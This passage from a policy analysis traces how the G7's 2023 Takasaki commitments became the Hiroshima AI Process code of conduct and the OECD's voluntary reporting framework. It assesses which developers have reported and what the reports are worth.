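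No public account identifies who wanted "risk-based" removed. American pressure is a plausible explanation, given the administration's views and its resistance on other issues in the same talks. Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* reported that the energy impact of AI was a sticking point with the United States and that the final text covered only energy consumption. The change of wording has no legal effect, and the AI Act remains risk-based. But governments defending such rules can no longer cite the latest G7 declaration in support.

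In Paris the ministers kept more of the practical aim of 2023 than of its vocabulary. They promised to start discussions aimed at "comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks", involving the OECD and an international network of government bodies that evaluate advanced AI. This is close to the workshop they had promised three years earlier, though "We will initiate" is a firmer commitment than "endeavor".

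A follow-up meeting took place online on 20 October 2026. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* that the French chair's statement noted convergence between members' approaches and recommended drawing on the work of ISO and the IEC, the European standards bodies and the OECD. The AI session included only the G7 members and the OECD, so it was not the broader discussion promised in Paris. It covered only the most capable models and risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so the seller of hiring software still has no common way to assess its product.

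## The plan for talks on generative AI and the Hiroshima AI Process

The G7's work on the most capable AI models began with paragraph 47 of the Takasaki declaration, which is three sentences long and doesn't mention Hiroshima. The G7 Digital and Tech Ministers first recognise a need to "take stock in the near term" of the opportunities and challenges of generative AI, and to keep promoting safety and trust as it develops. They then plan G7 discussions that "could include" governance, intellectual property (including copyright), transparency, disinformation and responsible use. Finally, they want the OECD to consider analysing the effects of new policies and GPAI to run practical projects.

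A single meeting, even by video, would have fulfilled the ministers' promise to hold talks on generative AI. They did not say that the talks should produce a document, let alone rules for AI companies.

### What the leaders changed

Three weeks later, the leaders put most of paragraph 47 into their own communiqué. The G7 (2023) text of 20 May lists the same five topics, still introduced by "could include", and gives the OECD and GPAI the same roles. But it now calls the need to take stock immediate, and it turns the ministers' plan into an instruction to set up a "Hiroshima AI process", run by a G7 working group, and hold the discussions by the end of the year.

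The leaders had added a name, a working group and a deadline. The deadline probably mattered most, because Japan's presidency ended with the year and its government likely wanted to finish a process named after Hiroshima before Italy took over.

The leaders' communiqué still asked only for "discussions on generative AI". According to the timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group that follows the process closely, the leaders directed ministers to develop an international framework for advanced AI systems. The ministers did later develop one, but the communiqué hadn't told them to.

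### From talks to a code of conduct

The working group began with the stocktaking, for which the OECD sent the G7 members a questionnaire and drafted a report in July and August. The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* presents the answers as a snapshot of the first half of 2023. Governments were worried about transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, security and safety. The first three were already in paragraph 47, as expected, since the OECD had based its work on the leaders' priorities. The report is useful as a record of these concerns, but it does not measure how much harm generative AI was doing.

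The ministers met online for an hour on 7 September, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting on Hiroshima AI* (2023), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. In the G7 statement from that meeting, they moved from planning talks to planning voluntary rules. They committed to write guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and listed ten draft principles.

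The leaders welcomed the finished principles and code on 30 October. The two documents have the same eleven headings, and the code explains each in more detail. In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, the members call on developers to:

1. identify, test for and reduce risks before and after release;
2. look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse once a system is in use;
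3. publish what each system can and cannot do, and which uses suit it;
4. share information on risks and incidents with other developers, governments, civil society and academics;
5. adopt and publish policies for managing risk;
6. protect models and data against outsiders and disloyal staff;
7. help users recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks, where this is technically feasible;
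8. give priority to research on safety, security and social risks;
9. give priority to systems that address problems such as climate change, health and education;
10. help to develop international technical standards and use them where appropriate;
11. manage the quality of data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Some of these actions are specific enough to check. Under the third, a developer should publish a report for every significant new release, including the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Others are closer to aspirations. Any AI company could probably point to some project on health or education, for example.

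One sentence in the code comes almost directly from paragraph 34 of the Takasaki declaration. Organisations should respect the rule of law, human rights, due process and democracy "while harnessing the opportunities of innovation". The G7 added diversity, fairness, non-discrimination and human-centricity to this list. The "five principles" of the press reports therefore reached a G7 text on AI six months later, but there they applied to the conduct of developers. In Takasaki, the ministers had been describing how governments should design their rules.

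On 1 December the ministers combined the OECD report, the guiding principles, the code and a set of joint projects into the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. Most of this had already appeared. The G7 (2023) statement mainly added the projects and a version of the principles for everyone who builds, supplies or uses advanced AI. The ministers also adopted a work plan for 2024 to win support from other governments, persuade developers to commit to the code, and propose ways to monitor them.

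The ministers described the result as the first successful international framework of its kind. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, called it "a promising signal of international alignment", though Habuka was a drafter of the Taskforce's principles and so not a detached observer. The ministers finished the framework a month before the leaders' deadline.

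*2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hazra and Bisagni, 2024), by the Toronto researchers who score G7 promises, assessed 20 of the summit's 653 commitments, but the AI process was not among them. The most closely related commitment it assessed was to increase trust in the "digital ecosystem" and counter authoritarian approaches. Members scored 94% on it, but the commitment is so broad that one can learn almost nothing about AI from the score.

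### From "generative" to "advanced"

Paragraph 47 and the leaders' mandate were about generative AI. By September the ministers were discussing "advanced" AI systems, with a focus on generative AI and foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks). They did not explain the change. The code defines advanced systems almost circularly, as the most advanced ones, including the most advanced foundation models and generative systems. The G7 set no threshold for computing power or ability.

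Replacing "generative" with "advanced" brought in different risks, because the new word refers to what a system can do rather than what it produces. The obvious worries about generative systems are about content, such as fake news and copied work. The testing section of the code starts instead with help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, followed by cyberattacks, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. None of these is in paragraph 47. Disinformation, bias and privacy come later in the code's list.

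The OECD then made the term much broader. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, explains that the definition the OECD uses for reporting on the code covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This would include a spam filter. The organisations that have reported include a Korean preparatory school and the Paris public transport operator RATP, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. This openness makes it easier to recruit participants, but a commitment written for a handful of laboratories now has to make sense for a school.

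### What became of the five topics

Transparency went furthest. It has its own action in the code and later became the subject of a separate reporting scheme.

Governance was also covered well, at least in the documents, since the principles and the code are mostly about how an organisation should manage its own risks. The G7 presented them as a stopgap for developers to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", though some members never intended to write such rules for AI in general.

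On disinformation, the G7 mainly tried to help people find out where content came from. It asked developers to attach information identifying the service or model behind a piece of content, and to build tools that let users check it. The December projects followed the same approach. One of them, the Global Challenge on Trust in the Age of Generative AI, was run with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO to test ideas for countering disinformation. Labels work only if the developer adds them, and someone running a disinformation campaign will look for a developer that does not add them.

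In December, the ministers added a twelfth principle, on responsible use, for all AI actors. These actors should improve their own digital skills and, where appropriate, other people's, and share information about new risks.

Copyright received the least attention. It was not in September's ten draft principles, although the ministers said they would keep considering it, and it was added to the code under the last action. The wording there is weaker than elsewhere in the code: developers "should" test their systems, but are only "encouraged" to adopt "appropriate safeguards" for copyright-protected content. The code leaves open whether a company needs permission to train a model on an author's book, which authors and AI companies dispute. G7 members have different copyright laws, so they were unlikely to agree on an answer within seven months.

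### A monitoring scheme becomes a questionnaire

In the code, the G7 had promised to propose "monitoring tools and mechanisms" to help organisations stay accountable. Italy took up the task during its 2024 presidency. At Trento in March, the ministers turned to the OECD for tools to monitor organisations that commit to the code voluntarily. Italy made the code's adoption one of its priorities, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Reporting* (2024). Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft of the Reporting Framework that summer, and the OECD opened the framework on 7 February 2025.

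The Reporting Framework monitors organisations through a questionnaire in which they describe themselves. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, including risk evaluation, security, incident management and the labelling of AI content. Organisations must attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge and renew them every year, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD then publishes the answers in full.

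Japan meanwhile sought other governments' support for the process. In May 2024 it launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group for countries that back the process, and a Partners' Community of companies and international organisations followed in February 2025. By March 2026 the Friends Group had 66 members and the Partners' Community 38, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends* (2026), by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The group announced an Action Plan 2026 at the end of that meeting in Tokyo. Joining is voluntary and does not require a government to pass any law, so the 66 members are better evidence of diplomatic goodwill than of changes in how anyone develops AI.

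### Who has reported

The first round produced 25 reports. On 28 May 2026, just before the G7 ministers met in Paris, the OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework, and the ministers welcomed it in their declaration (Digital Watch, *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI, resilience*). More than 50 organisations had already pledged to use it, according to the OECD (2026) announcement. The OECD's public list shows 35 further reports by the end of November, 31 of them published together on 2 October. Only about 20 of the organisations that pledged had submitted one of these reports. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so the others have not missed a deadline, but its next analysis will not include reports that arrived after 1 September.

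The record of the best-known developers is uneven:

| Developer | Report in 2025 | Pledge for version 2.0 | Report in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No |

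No Chinese organisation has reported either. The scheme therefore covers several of the leading American laboratories and leaves out some of their main competitors.

Encouragement from a host government seems to matter, judging by the national figures. Japan, which started the process, supplied nine of the first 25 reports, more than any other country, while France supplied none. In 2026, when France held the chair and the launch took place in Paris, French organisations supplied ten of the 35 new reports and Japanese organisations supplied eight. No British or Italian organisation has reported in either round, even though Italy oversaw the framework's development.

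### What the reports are worth

The OECD's own assessment is favourable. Perset and Fialho Esposito, in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, studied 20 of the first reports. In its press release, the OECD (2025) highlighted increasingly sophisticated ways of evaluating and reducing risk, such as adversarial testing and using AI tools to understand how models behave. The OECD's *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management* adds that methods of identifying risk vary as much as the risks do, and finds signs of a "cultural shift towards voluntary transparency".

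The analysis is a good guide to what 20 volunteers chose to tell the public about themselves, but the last finding goes too far. This was the first round, so there was no earlier one to compare it with, and the sample did not include companies that prefer to stay silent.

Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They read 24 of the first reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", so organisations confirmed, for example, that they had a privacy policy but gave little detail about its contents. Most did not clearly separate current practices from plans, and they rarely gave figures such as error rates.

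The researchers also noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny, which could have answered in the most detail, sometimes gave less detail and linked to their own published documents instead. Companies can change the linked pages, which makes it harder to follow a company over time. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers has since joined Amazon's cloud business. These ties do not seem to have softened the findings on large developers much, since those findings are unflattering.

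A hospital choosing between two suppliers of a medical chatbot, for example, could learn from their reports whether each has a safety team and a way to report faults. But if one supplier reported on its whole company and the other on a single model, the hospital could not tell from the reports which chatbot makes fewer dangerous mistakes. It would have to ask the suppliers for test results, though the reports might help it decide what to ask.

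CAIDP has a more basic objection to relying on voluntary commitments. It belongs to the Partners' Community and has praised the first reports as a meaningful step towards accountability. But in June 2025 its leaders told the G7 that "voluntary commitments will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights", and called for enforceable laws based on the same principles. The OECD's disclaimers support at least part of this criticism. The OECD does not review or verify what organisations submit, so a company could exaggerate its safety testing without being checked. Listing an organisation also doesn't mean that the OECD endorses it or certifies that it complies with the code.

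Supporters can answer that common questions still make practices easier to compare, and that a voluntary scheme can attract countries that would never accept a treaty. Both points have some merit. Before 2025, a reader had to piece together each company's practices from whatever it published. Reporting can also help the company itself, because someone has to find out who is responsible for what. Bogen and colleagues describe organisations using the exercise to identify gaps in their own procedures.

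Reporting is less international than the size of the Friends Group suggests. Thirty of the 35 reports from 2026 came from organisations in G7 countries, and only three came from outside both the G7 and the EU (two from South Korea and one from India). This may be partly because organisations have to be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI or adheres to the OECD's AI recommendation. In January 2026 this rule appeared to exclude organisations in 13 Friends Group countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, even though their governments had been invited to support the code that the reports cover.

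Version 2.0 should make the reports easier to compare. It has a simpler structure and separate questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or use AI systems, and it covers newer technology such as AI agents. It does less about verification. Bogen and colleagues had suggested that organisations state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, who did the checking, when, and what they found. The OECD would not have to certify anything, and the hospital would know which answers it could rely on. The OECD did not include this suggestion among the main changes it announced in May.
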